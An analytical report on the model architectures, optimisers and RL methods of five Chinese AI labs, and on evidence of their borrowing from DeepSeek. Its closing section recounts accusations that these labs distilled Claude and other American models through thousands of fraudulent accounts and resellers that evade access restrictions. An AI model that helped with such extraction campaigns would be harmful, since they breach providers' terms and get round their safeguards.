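An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW, the usual optimiser, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon, the American method that Moonshot adapted for very large models, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once. Any matrix of proposed changes *M* equals a product UΣVᵀ, where the numbers in Σ give the strength of the change in each direction. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon replaces *M* with approximately UVᵀ, which makes all directions about equally strong, so the model also learns from weak but useful signals.

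At large scale, Muon tended to make attention unstable. An attention layer multiplies the current token's query, the *q* in MoBA's formula, by each earlier token's key, and exponentiates the resulting scores. If the scores grow into the hundreds, one token gets nearly all the attention, and training can suddenly become unstable.

*Kimi K2* (2025) presents Moonshot's solution, MuonClip, which adds a check called QK-Clip to Muon. The model runs many copies of attention in parallel, called heads. After each update, the training program finds the largest score in each head and, if it exceeds a set limit, scales down the two weight matrices that produce that head's queries and keys. For example, if the limit is 100 and the score is 400, the program halves the weights in both matrices, which brings the score down to 100. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any loss spikes, which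 are sudden jumps in training error that can ruin a run. QK-Clip directly limits the oversized scores, but one smooth run doesn't prove that it prevented the spikes.

Moonshot's next big change was to attention itself. An ordinary attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) instead keeps one matrix of 128 by 128 numbers per head, however long the text is. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains what happens when a new token arrives:

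1. The layer fades each of the matrix's 128 rows at its own rate, which depends on the token.
2. It looks up what the matrix currently returns for the token's key, and subtracts some or all of it.
3. It writes in the token's own key and value.
4. It multiplies the matrix by the token's query to get the output.

KDA's main novelty is the 128 separate rates. Gated DeltaNet, an earlier published method, fades the whole matrix at a single rate. Moonshot compared the two on three artificial tasks: reversing a sequence, recalling the value paired with a key, and tracking a stack of items. KDA did at least as well at every length tested, and on the first two tasks it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps.

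A fixed-size matrix cannot retrieve every exact word from far back in the text, so Moonshot kept one ordinary layer for every three KDA layers. It tried this ratio in October 2025 on Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found from the released files that Kimi K3 has 58 times as many parameters and almost exactly the same mix of layers. K3's model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 layers of multi-head latent attention (MLA), a compressed form of attention from DeepSeek.

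At K3's maximum length of about a million tokens, this mix needs roughly 29 gigabytes of memory per text at 16-bit precision, compared with 112 gigabytes if all 93 layers used MLA. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, it needs more memory than MLA alone.

K3 also uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, which makes it hard to spread tokens evenly among them. Experts that are chosen more often get more training, which makes them even more likely to be chosen. DeepSeek's method raises or lowers each expert's score by a fixed amount after every training step. With nearly a thousand experts, this either overshoots or takes too long. Moonshot's method, Quantile Balancing, uses one batch of scores to calculate how much to adjust each expert's score so that every expert gets an equal share of tokens.

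In its announcement of K3, Moonshot says the model is about 2.5 times as efficient overall as K2 at turning computing power into capability. That figure includes gains from better data and training recipes, so it doesn't show how much the architecture contributed.

### Alibaba's hybrid models and GSPO

Alibaba's Qwen team also mixes linear and ordinary attention in a ratio of three to one, but uses Gated DeltaNet for the linear layers. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares three models with 25 billion parameters each, trained on 480 billion tokens. The model with ordinary attention throughout averaged 49.9% across nine benchmarks. One that replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with layers limited to the last 128 tokens averaged 51.2%, and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8%. At least at this size, the hybrid outperformed the model with ordinary attention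 throughout, even though it needs less compute.

Alibaba also tested removing the signals that tell the ordinary attention layers where each token is in the text. This made little difference in pre-training, but after post-training the model was much more likely to go on writing forever, so Alibaba kept the signals. Moonshot left them out of K3, relying on KDA's fading to convey how recent a token is.

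For the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Alibaba also made the remaining ordinary layers sparse. A small network scores blocks of four tokens and picks up to 512 of them for full attention. At a million tokens, this makes the attention layers 7.6 times faster at reading a text and 4.9 times faster at writing one.

Flash-Next is a very sparse mixture of experts, with 125 billion parameters of which 6 billion are active, plus a large lookup table of short word sequences. In tests of the pre-trained models, it beats Alibaba's previous flagship on eight of 14 benchmarks and trails by at most 2.6 points on the rest. It has about a third as many active parameters and was trained on about a third as many tokens, so training took roughly a ninth of the computing power.

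Alibaba's best-known contribution to RL is Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which it published in July 2025 and used for its Qwen3 models. RL programs usually make several updates from one batch of attempts, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote them. To correct for this, GRPO compares the new and old probabilities of each token separately. In a mixture of experts, a small update can send a token to different experts and make its probability jump, so these corrections are noisy. GSPO makes one correction for the whole answer:

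correction = (new probability of the answer / old probability)^(1 / number of tokens)

Suppose one token in a 1,000-token answer becomes three times as probable and the others don't change. GRPO's correction factor for that token is 3, but GSPO's correction factor for the whole answer is only about 1.001.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax adopted linear attention before Moonshot and Alibaba did in their large models. Seven of every eight layers in MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, used a form of it called lightning attention, which splits a text into blocks, compares tokens directly within each block, and passes a running summary from one block to the next. The amount of computation so grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. MiniMax kept the design for M1, its reasoning model of June 2025, but later gave it up.

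M1 also introduced an RL method called CISPO. Common RL methods ignore a token for the rest of a batch once its probability has changed too much. MiniMax noticed that many of these tokens were words such as "However" and "Wait", which are rare but often mark the point where a model starts to correct itself. CISPO limits how much such a token can affect training but never drops it. In MiniMax's test on an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, CISPO matched the mathematics results of ByteDance's DAPO method in half as many steps.

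In October 2025, MiniMax went back to full attention for M2. Its researchers said hybrid models had looked as good as ordinary ones on popular benchmarks in small experiments, but larger hybrids were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The supporting software was also immature. Linear attention was sensitive to low-precision storage and did not work well with standard tools for reusing text that a model had already read.

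Moonshot released Kimi Linear the same month and had access to the same published research, but reached the opposite conclusion. It later wrote its own software for reusing already-read text with KDA, which removed one of MiniMax's objections. The two decisions are good evidence that neither lab was simply following the other or working from a common plan.

MiniMax's next design, used in M3, was sparse rather than linear attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes how it works. A small scoring network rates every earlier token, and each block of 128 tokens gets the rating of its best token. The model uses these ratings to choose 16 blocks, always including the current one, and applies ordinary attention to them, so it never attends to more than 2,048 tokens. Lai and colleagues trained a 109-billion-parameter model with this design on three trillion tokens, and it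 did about as well as one with ordinary attention. At a million tokens, ordinary attention took 28.4 times as much computation as the sparse version. This test was much larger than Alibaba's 25-billion-parameter comparisons, and its size matters given MiniMax's earlier experience with small experiments.

### Zhipu's borrowed attention and RL system

Zhipu's most distinctive design choice was to give GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, about two and a half times the usual number of attention heads for its width. The extra heads did not reduce the training loss, the average of the −log *p* penalty, but they improved scores on reasoning benchmarks. Moonshot had done the opposite with K2 earlier that month, using 64 heads where DeepSeek-V3 had 128. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), Moonshot had found that doubling the number would improve the loss by only 0.5–1.2% but add 83% to the computation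 for a text of 128,000 tokens. Both choices are reasonable, since Moonshot was trying to reduce the computation needed for long tasks and Zhipu was trying to improve reasoning.

Zhipu's recent attention layers, by contrast, are largely other labs' work. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen et al., 2026), a survey by Alibaba researchers, lists GLM-5.3 as using DeepSeek's sparse attention on top of DeepSeek's MLA. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 layers of Moonshot's KDA and 11 of DeepSeek-style sparse attention. Zhipu added a way for neighbouring layers to share one list of relevant tokens, since they would mostly pick the same ones. Alibaba tried this in one of its hybrid models and found that it reduced accuracy on long texts. That result may not apply to GLM-5.3, because three linear layers separated each pair of layers that shared a list in Alibaba's model.

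Zhipu did more original work on its RL system, slime, which it has released as open source. In RL for agents, one attempt may take far longer than another, and a simple system leaves most of its chips idle until the slowest attempt finishes. For these tasks, slime uses separate groups of chips to generate attempts and to train, so training can continue with the attempts that have finished. The drawback is that some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. For short reasoning tasks, where less time is lost to waiting, slime does both jobs on the same chips.

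### DeepSeek's additions in V4

Many of DeepSeek's designs have spread to other labs, but V4 introduced several components that the other four model families had not adopted in the same form. One concerns the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. Researchers at ByteDance had proposed hyper-connections, which replace it with several parallel streams and learn how to mix them. Mixing can amplify the streams, and the effect compounds with each layer. If each of V4-Pro's 61 layers made them 10% stronger (an invented figure), they would end up more than 300 times as strong.

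DeepSeek's version, introduced in *mHC* (2025), restricts how the streams can mix. Every entry in the mixing matrix must be zero or positive, and every row and column must add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot amplify them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the training program enforces these rules by rescaling the columns and rows in turn 20 times.

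Alibaba has tested this design against its own. In models with 25 billion parameters, DeepSeek's method raised the average benchmark score from 50.9% to 54.5%. Alibaba's alternative, which reads the streams in finer detail and doesn't mix them, scored 54.7%. Alibaba found that mixing added little once the model could read and write the streams flexibly enough. The test confirms that DeepSeek's overall design works, but suggests that the mixing, which DeepSeek worked hard to stabilise, may be unnecessary.

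Alibaba also tested Attention Residuals, the component of Moonshot's K3 that lets a layer read selectively from earlier layers. The strongest version of Attention Residuals had the same training loss as Alibaba's own design, 1.762, compared with 1.789 for a standard model. Adding a gate that Alibaba had invented lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.758. Alibaba has little reason to exaggerate a rival's results, so these tests are more convincing than a lab's tests of its own ideas.

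V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer. One kind merges every four tokens into a single entry and, in V4-Pro, attends to only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the resulting entries, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. Both also attend to the last 128 tokens without merging them. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for stored text, although it has more active parameters.

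DeepSeek's account of its trouble training V4 reads like a record of real experiments. The loss kept spiking, and restarting from an earlier point helped only for a while. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the choice of experts seemed to make worse. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters stopped the spikes. The method adds about 20% to training time, so the program turns it on only after a spike. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why the method works.

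DeepSeek had changed the design again by September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model split into an encoder and a decoder, with new versions of the attention mechanism and hyper-connections.

### The flagships compared

The table compares the largest open-weight model each lab had released by September 2026. A model name in brackets means the method comes from another model in the same family and may have changed.

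| Model | Total parameters (active) | Attention | Optimiser | RL method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 69 KDA layers, 24 MLA layers | Per-Head Muon | Specialists merged into one model |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | Three Gated DeltaNet layers to one full-attention layer | Muon (Flash-Next) | GSPO (Qwen3) |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion (40 billion) | DeepSeek's sparse attention, with shared token lists | Muon (GLM-4.5) | GRPO variant (GLM-4.5) |
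| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion (23 billion) | 57 block-sparse layers, 3 full-attention layers | AdamW (MiniMax-01) | CISPO (M1) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Two kinds of compressed attention, alternating | Muon | GRPO specialists merged into one model |

All five models are mixtures of experts and keep some way of looking up individual passages in a text. Tan and colleagues surveyed 14 model families, including some from outside China, and concluded that attention designs are diversifying rather than converging.

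The four labs that use Muon don't all use it the same way. Muon uses a quick approximation that replaces each strength *s* with as + bs³ + cs⁵ several times. With the usual values of *a*, *b* and *c*, a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 and then 0.99, but then keeps varying between about 0.7 and 1.1. DeepSeek therefore finishes with two rounds that use different values and bring the strength very close to 1. It doesn't use QK-Clip, because V4 rescales queries and keys before comparing them. Alibaba trained Flash-Next without clipping and had no spikes. Moonshot now applies Muon to each attention head separately.

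The labs' post-training is more alike than their architectures. One shared method is to distill a lab's own specialist models into a single model. DeepSeek trains separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trains one model to imitate them all. That model writes its own answers, and training improves it using the probabilities the specialists assign to those answers. According to *Kimi K3 — Research Notes* (Diogenes, 2026), Moonshot did much the same for K3 with nine specialists. Zhipu had already combined specialists into one model for GLM-4.5.

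### What the differences rule out

A model's answers don't show how many experts it has, what its layers store or which optimiser trained it, so no lab could have got KDA, CISPO or DeepSeek's mixing rule by training on Claude's answers. Each lab needed people who could follow published research, write fast code for their chips, and run experiments on models large enough for the results to matter.

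A lab could have stolen a design idea and then run its own ablations. American companies keep most details of their best models secret, so outsiders can't compare those models with K3 or V4. But a lab that had stolen a finished American design would have little reason to build two generations of models on lightning attention and then drop it, or to publish a training fix that nobody fully understands.

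An unusual architecture is also some evidence that a model wasn't built from stolen weights, but a thief could disguise a stolen model by changing its attention. Tan and colleagues describe several methods for converting a trained model to a different kind of attention, and MiniMax says its sparse attention can be added to an existing model with almost no loss. However, attention accounts for only a small share of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, and the expert layers would still resemble the original's unless the thief retrained them heavily.

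American models may also have helped with the engineering. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's optimisation of low-level chip code late in the project. If engineers at any of the labs used Claude or ChatGPT for such work before their own models were good enough, the American models contributed to the architecture without anyone distilling them.

The different designs are weak evidence about whether the labs shared an American source of training data. A lab that trains on Claude's answers still has to choose an architecture, so five different architectures are about as probable with heavy distillation as without it. The differences are evidence that the labs didn't all copy one stolen design, because that would have made the models more alike.

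### How much the designs explain

Most of these inventions reduce the computing power needed to train or run models, which can improve capability indirectly by letting a lab do more training. For example, a lab with a fifth of an American rival's computing power (an invented figure) that uses it 2.5 times as efficiently can train as if it had half the rival's. More efficient attention also lets a lab generate more attempts for RL, especially on long tasks. Some work aims at capability directly, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training that teaches a model to divide a task among several copies of itself. American labs make their own improvements too but rarely publish them, so it's unclear whether Chinese labs are more efficient overall.

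Benchmark scores suggest that architecture explains only part of the labs' progress. DeepSeek's August update of V4-Pro scored 6.0 points higher on the ECI than the April version, about as much as the frontier advances in five months. Both versions are the same size and use the same kind of attention, so the improvement came from further training. K3.1 Pro's large gain at command-line programming also came from further training.

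Labs with different designs have also reached similar scores. When the labs were nearly level in February 2026, MiniMax's best model used ordinary full attention, Moonshot's used MLA, and DeepSeek's and Zhipu's used DeepSeek's sparse attention. The labs may have been about equally good at different approaches, or something else could have determined all their scores, such as similar training data or amounts of computing power.

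Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, suggest several other reasons for the labs' recent progress. They think the labs have much more computing power than they did a generation ago, partly through smuggled chips and data centres abroad, and that few users compete for it. Lambert had also heard that Chinese labs were starting to buy training data and RL environments. Both describe research teams of a few hundred people, mostly in their twenties, who concentrate on one model. They admit much of this is hard to verify.

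In Alibaba's ablations, which changed the design but kept the data the same, better attention added 3.9 points to the benchmark average in one test, and a better residual stream added 3.8 in another. Training one design twice, with and without the answers of American models, would give better evidence of where the labs' capabilities came from, but the labs publish far less about their data than about their architectures.

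## DeepSeek's published designs as a shared source

Several important parts of the five model families come from DeepSeek. Between January 2024 and September 2025, it published four designs that other Chinese labs adopted: a layout for mixtures of experts, an RL method, and two ways of making attention more efficient. Technical reports and the configuration files that list open-weight models' settings show which labs used these designs and what they changed.

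### Latent attention

The key-value cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model does not have to compute them again. The cache takes up memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, stores a short summary of each token instead. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the steps. The layer starts with its current representation of the token, a list *h* of 7,168 numbers, and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a list *c* of only 512. It stores *c*, and other learned matrices can turn *c* back into keys and values for every head:

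c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c

The model learns these matrices during training, so it learns which information to keep. The layer encodes the token's position separately in another 64 numbers that all the heads share.

With ordinary attention, each of V3's 128 heads would store a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token, for a total of 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 512 + 64 = 576, about 57 times fewer. Across V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, the stored numbers for a text of 128,000 tokens take up about 9 gigabytes instead of 512 gigabytes.

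The factor of 57 overstates what other labs gained, because many had already replaced ordinary attention with grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several heads share one key and one value. With eight groups, GQA stores 2,048 numbers per token, only 3.6 times as many as MLA. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that GQA performs worse than ordinary attention and MLA performs better, which would make MLA attractive even to a lab with enough memory. Zhipu's tests were less favourable to MLA.

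### Small experts and GRPO

DeepSeekMoE, from January 2024, changed the usual mixture of experts in two ways. First, it splits the experts into smaller ones and uses more of them at a time. If a layer has 64 experts and uses two for each token, there are 2,016 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and using eight for each token takes the same amount of computation but allows about 410 trillion combinations, so the model can match experts to tokens much more precisely. Second, DeepSeekMoE sets aside shared experts that process every token. These learn the patterns that all text has in common, so the other experts don't each have to learn them. Each of V3's mixture layers has one shared expert and 256 others, of which eight run for any one token.

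DeepSeek introduced GRPO, an RL method that compares each attempt with its group's average, in a February 2024 paper on DeepSeekMath, a small mathematics model. Older methods usually train a separate value model about as large as the main model. GRPO doesn't need one, which saves memory and computation. Interconnects calls GRPO one of the main drivers of R1. Zhipu used a variant of it for GLM-4.5, and Alibaba's GSPO keeps the group comparison.

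### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

MLA shrinks what the model stores about each token, but the model still attends to every token. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which arrived with V3.2-Exp in September 2025, adds a small network called an indexer to choose the tokens worth attending to. *LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training with very long texts, gives the formula. When the model is working on token *t*, the indexer scores each earlier token *s* as

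score(t, s) = Σ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

Here *kₛ* is a short key for the earlier token, and each indexer head *j* has its own query *qⱼ* and weight *wⱼ*. The model then attends only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. The indexer still scores every token, which limits the saving. Zhipu estimates that DSA cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts.

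A lab can add DSA to a model it has already trained, so rivals could try DSA without training a new one from scratch. The lab first trains the indexer alone, then trains the whole model for a while with the selection switched on.

### What Moonshot kept and changed

Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2*, says openly that K2 has a "similar design to DeepSeek-V3", and compares the two:

| | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Kimi K2 (July 2025) |
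|---|---|---|
| Attention | MLA | MLA |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Width of the model | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Width of each expert | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Experts per layer (active) | 256 (8) | 384 (8) |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |
| Restricts which machines a token's experts can be on | Yes | No |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |

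A language model does not need exactly 61 layers, and two labs working separately would be unlikely to choose both that number and the same two widths. The match would therefore suggest copying even if Moonshot had not named its source.

Moonshot had tested its changes to DeepSeek's design. In small models with eight active experts, the error kept falling as Moonshot added more experts to choose from. A model with K2's ratio of 48 total experts per active expert needed about 13% less computation to reach the same error as a model with V3's ratio of 32, which is a modest improvement.

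The borrowing also shows in the software. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the configuration file of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, from June 2026, names its text model's type as "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM". Software written to run DeepSeek's model could run Moonshot's with little extra work, which is a practical reason to keep a rival's layout. Moonshot did its own pre-training, and K2 has different numbers of experts and attention heads, so the label does not mean that Moonshot reused DeepSeek's weights.

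Moonshot kept borrowing designs after developing its own linear attention, KDA. Kimi K3 still has 24 MLA layers, which, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, store only the 512-number summary because K3 has no separate position signals. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3.1 Pro replaced MLA with DSA in those layers. He also traces K3's method of compressing the input to its experts to Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model from the American company Nvidia.

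### What Zhipu needed to make the designs work

Zhipu switched to MLA, DeepSeek's attention design, with GLM-5 in February 2026, and at first it made Zhipu's models worse. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that replacing GQA with MLA lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 53.3 to 48.9, and on a coding test from 38.5 to 33.5. DeepSeek had trained V3 with the AdamW optimiser, but Zhipu was using Muon. Zhipu changed Muon to update each attention head separately, which raised the scores to 51.8 and 36.7. Zhipu says MLA then matched GQA, though the two scores regained only about two-thirds of what they had lost.

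MLA also requires more arithmetic when the model generates text. Each comparison between tokens involves 576 numbers, against 128 in GQA. DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit Nvidia's H800 chip, and Zhipu considered that number wrong for other hardware. Zhipu cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger, which reduced the arithmetic for generating text without changing the size of the model. This mattered because Zhipu was adapting GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips.

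DSA was easier to adopt. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens to adapt its model to DSA, while Zhipu used 20 billion and found that the adapted model did about as well as the original.

Zhipu chose DSA on the basis of its own experiments comparing it with other designs. On a test of finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens, a 9-billion-parameter model lost 30 points when half its layers could attend only to nearby text, and 11 points when half used Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention that Alibaba prefers. A different Zhipu model lost only 0.35 points with DSA. The comparison may be unfair to Gated DeltaNet, because Zhipu added it to a finished model and labs can also build it in from the start.

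### The family tree

The tree follows DeepSeek's attention designs from one model to the next:

- DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024): introduces MLA
  - DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025)
    - Kimi K2 (July 2025): more experts, fewer heads
      - Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code (January to June 2026): same layout
      - Kimi K3 (July 2026): MLA in 24 of 93 layers, KDA in the rest
        - Kimi K3.1 Pro (released October 2026, weights November 2026): DSA replaces MLA
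    - LongCat-Flash, from Meituan (September 2025): modified MLA
    - DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (September 2025): introduces DSA
      - GLM-5 (February 2026): MLA and DSA
        - GLM-5.2 (June 2026): only 21 of 78 layers run an indexer, and the others reuse its choices
        - GLM-5.3-Flash (2026): DSA in 11 layers, Moonshot's KDA in 34

GLM-5.3-Flash also uses the constrained hyper-connections from DeepSeek-V4, as Raschka notes in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, so it combines inventions from two of Zhipu's rivals. DeepSeek has also adopted designs from elsewhere, such as Muon.

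Alibaba and MiniMax did not use DeepSeek's attention designs. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) says that Alibaba's models from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 all combined Gated DeltaNet with a form of ordinary attention. MiniMax used three other designs in succession. Like DeepSeek, though, Alibaba used small experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 on the same main line of design, although they differ in whether they have shared experts and how they balance the load.

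The sparse attention in MiniMax-M3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also resembles DeepSeek's DSA, which came out first. Both models use a small network to pick blocks of earlier text totaling at most 2,048 tokens, the same limit as in DSA. The match could be a coincidence, since engineers like powers of two, but 1,024 and 4,096 would have been just as natural. Alibaba and MiniMax probably took at least the general idea from DeepSeek and built their own versions.

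### Labs that started after DeepSeek-R1

In *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* (November 2025), Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, observed that some Chinese labs with top benchmark scores had begun building foundation models only after R1. Lambert added that many Chinese companies had taken only six months to roughly match the best open models.

Lambert did not name these labs. The same passage mentions Zhipu, Meituan and Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, as labs that might soon become well known. Zhipu, founded in 2019, is clearly not a late starter. Ant already had a series of open models, Ling, by mid-2025, but that does not show when it began.

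Meituan fits the description best. Interconnects left it out of a ranking of 19 Chinese labs in summer 2025, and in September it released LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters. In Meituan's own tests, reported in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the model was comparable to DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 among models that answer without long reasoning. Meituan released it about eight months after DeepSeek released R1, though it may have started work before then.

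Meituan's LongCat-Flash relies heavily on DeepSeek's designs. It uses DeepSeek's MLA with added scaling factors, and a refined version of DeepSeek's method for balancing experts. Meituan also adopted "zero-computation" experts from other published research. These return their input unchanged, so the model uses less computation on easy tokens. It activates between 18.6 billion and 31.3 billion parameters per token.

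Meituan's money also helped. The company says it trained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, using tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in nearly two months, using 2,048 chips. A company with DeepSeek's reports but only a few hundred chips could not have done what Meituan did.

Xiaomi also rose quickly, but with less help from DeepSeek's attention designs. As of summer 2025 it had released only small models, and Interconnects was unsure whether Xiaomi meant to compete at the frontier. By October 2026 it had one of the strongest open-weight models. Its MiMo-V2.6 Pro uses GQA and layers that attend only to nearby text, so a lab that rose late could do well without DeepSeek's MLA or DSA.

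These cases make it less likely that building a near-frontier model requires a stolen secret or many years of experience. They don't show how much DeepSeek's designs contributed. R1 also proved that a Chinese lab could build a reasoning model, and its licence let others train on its answers. R1 encouraged openness too. According to Interconnects, Moonshot and StepFun kept their early models closed but began releasing weights after R1, which gave later entrants more to learn from.

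### How borrowing changes the count

The five labs should count as fewer than five independent successes, because labs that build on the same designs did not each invent them separately. Suppose the successes of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu had a correlation of 0.6 because of the shared designs, while Alibaba's and MiniMax's were independent. By the earlier formula, the first three would count as 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4, independent successes, and all five as about 3.4.

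DeepSeek's designs alone probably would not produce a correlation as high as 0.6, because labs that used them did not consistently do better. Qwen 3.8 Max, which does not use MLA, scored between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's updated V4-Pro on the ECI. Zhipu did not catch up when it switched to DeepSeek's designs, and GLM-5 was slightly further behind the frontier than GLM-4.6 had been. The designs may still have let Zhipu build a model twice as large.

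We already know that Moonshot and Zhipu borrowed DeepSeek's published designs, so each lab's success is separate evidence that it could turn a published design into a working model. Zhipu's trouble with MLA shows that this took skill. Premise 3 therefore fails if it means that the labs invented their models separately, but it holds up better if it means that each had the ability to build one.

None of this is evidence of theft. DeepSeek offered its work to everyone, and the labs that used it generally said so. Although the source is Chinese, labs in other countries can use it too. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with the same 61 layers, 256 experts and one shared expert. DeepSeek may have stolen an idea and published it as its own, but there is no public evidence that it did so with any of these four designs.

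### Whether the shared source is partly American

DeepSeek's designs build partly, and lawfully, on published American research. Google researchers invented the transformer and GShard, the earlier mixture-of-experts design with which DeepSeek compares its own. DeepSeek's GRPO simplifies PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017.

A more serious objection is that DeepSeek may have trained its models on answers from American models. If it did, labs that built on DeepSeek's work might have benefited indirectly from those answers.

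Whether other labs inherited anything DeepSeek may have distilled from American models depends on what they took from DeepSeek. The equations for MLA and DSA contain no training data, so a lab that trains its own model with them receives none of DeepSeek's. Their value doesn't depend on DeepSeek's data either. Zhipu gave its MLA and DSA models the same fine-tuning examples, and the two performed equally well. DeepSeek's attention designs would therefore be just as useful to other labs even if DeepSeek distilled American models on a large scale.

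The objection is stronger against GRPO. DeepSeek acknowledges that the training data of R1's base model included answers from OpenAI's models, and those answers may be one reason GRPO worked so well for DeepSeek. A lab that copied the method without a similarly prepared base model might have gained less from it.

DeepSeek's answers and weights could pass on American data directly. The Singaporean company Skywork built its OR1 reasoning model on an Alibaba model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. If R1 had learned from American models, some of what it learned could have reached OR1 without Skywork needing to query an American model. DeepSeek also used answers from R1-type models to teach V3 to reason. A lab that fine-tuned on V3's answers could therefore have been two steps removed from an American source without knowing it.

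## What is known about Chinese labs' distillation of American models

Other labs may have acquired data from American models indirectly, through DeepSeek's published answers and weights. American companies and agencies accuse all five labs of also collecting such data directly, by querying American models in violation of the providers' terms. Outsiders have seen most of the evidence only in summaries that the companies publish.

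### The first counts, February to June 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gives the most detailed early figures. Anthropic says three labs had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab wanted | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
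| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched MiniMax's product roadmap |

DeepSeek's use of Claude for grading differs from ordinary distillation. Claude scored answers against a list of criteria, and those scores could serve as rewards in RL. The lab's model would then learn from its own attempts, with Claude's scores determining which ones are rewarded. This lets a lab use RL on tasks such as essay writing, where no program can check the answer.

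The evidence of intent is strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might switch as quickly, but probably wouldn't also send huge numbers of near-identical requests about a few narrow skills.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much each lab gained. Grading an answer may take one exchange, while an agent working through a programming task needs one for every step. If MiniMax's tasks took 50 exchanges each (an invented figure) and DeepSeek's took one, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 tasks, and its lead over DeepSeek would shrink from 87 to 1 in exchanges to less than 2 to 1 in tasks.

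The way labs get access also makes the counts uncertain. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs go through resellers, cloud platforms and services that pool many customers' requests. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. SCSP points out that using such a service doesn't prove that a customer is distilling. Anthropic therefore had to decide which requests came from which lab, and outsiders can't check how well it did.

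Other American companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. Lawfare reports that Google described a 100,000-query attack on its Gemini models.

On 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made the same accusation in a memo to federal agencies, blaming "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three labs Anthropic had named, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

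Like the labs, these accusers are not independent of one another. Fudan University cites a Bloomberg report from early April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In its memo, the White House also promised closer cooperation between government and companies. So when a company and an agency name the same lab, both may be relying on the same logs.

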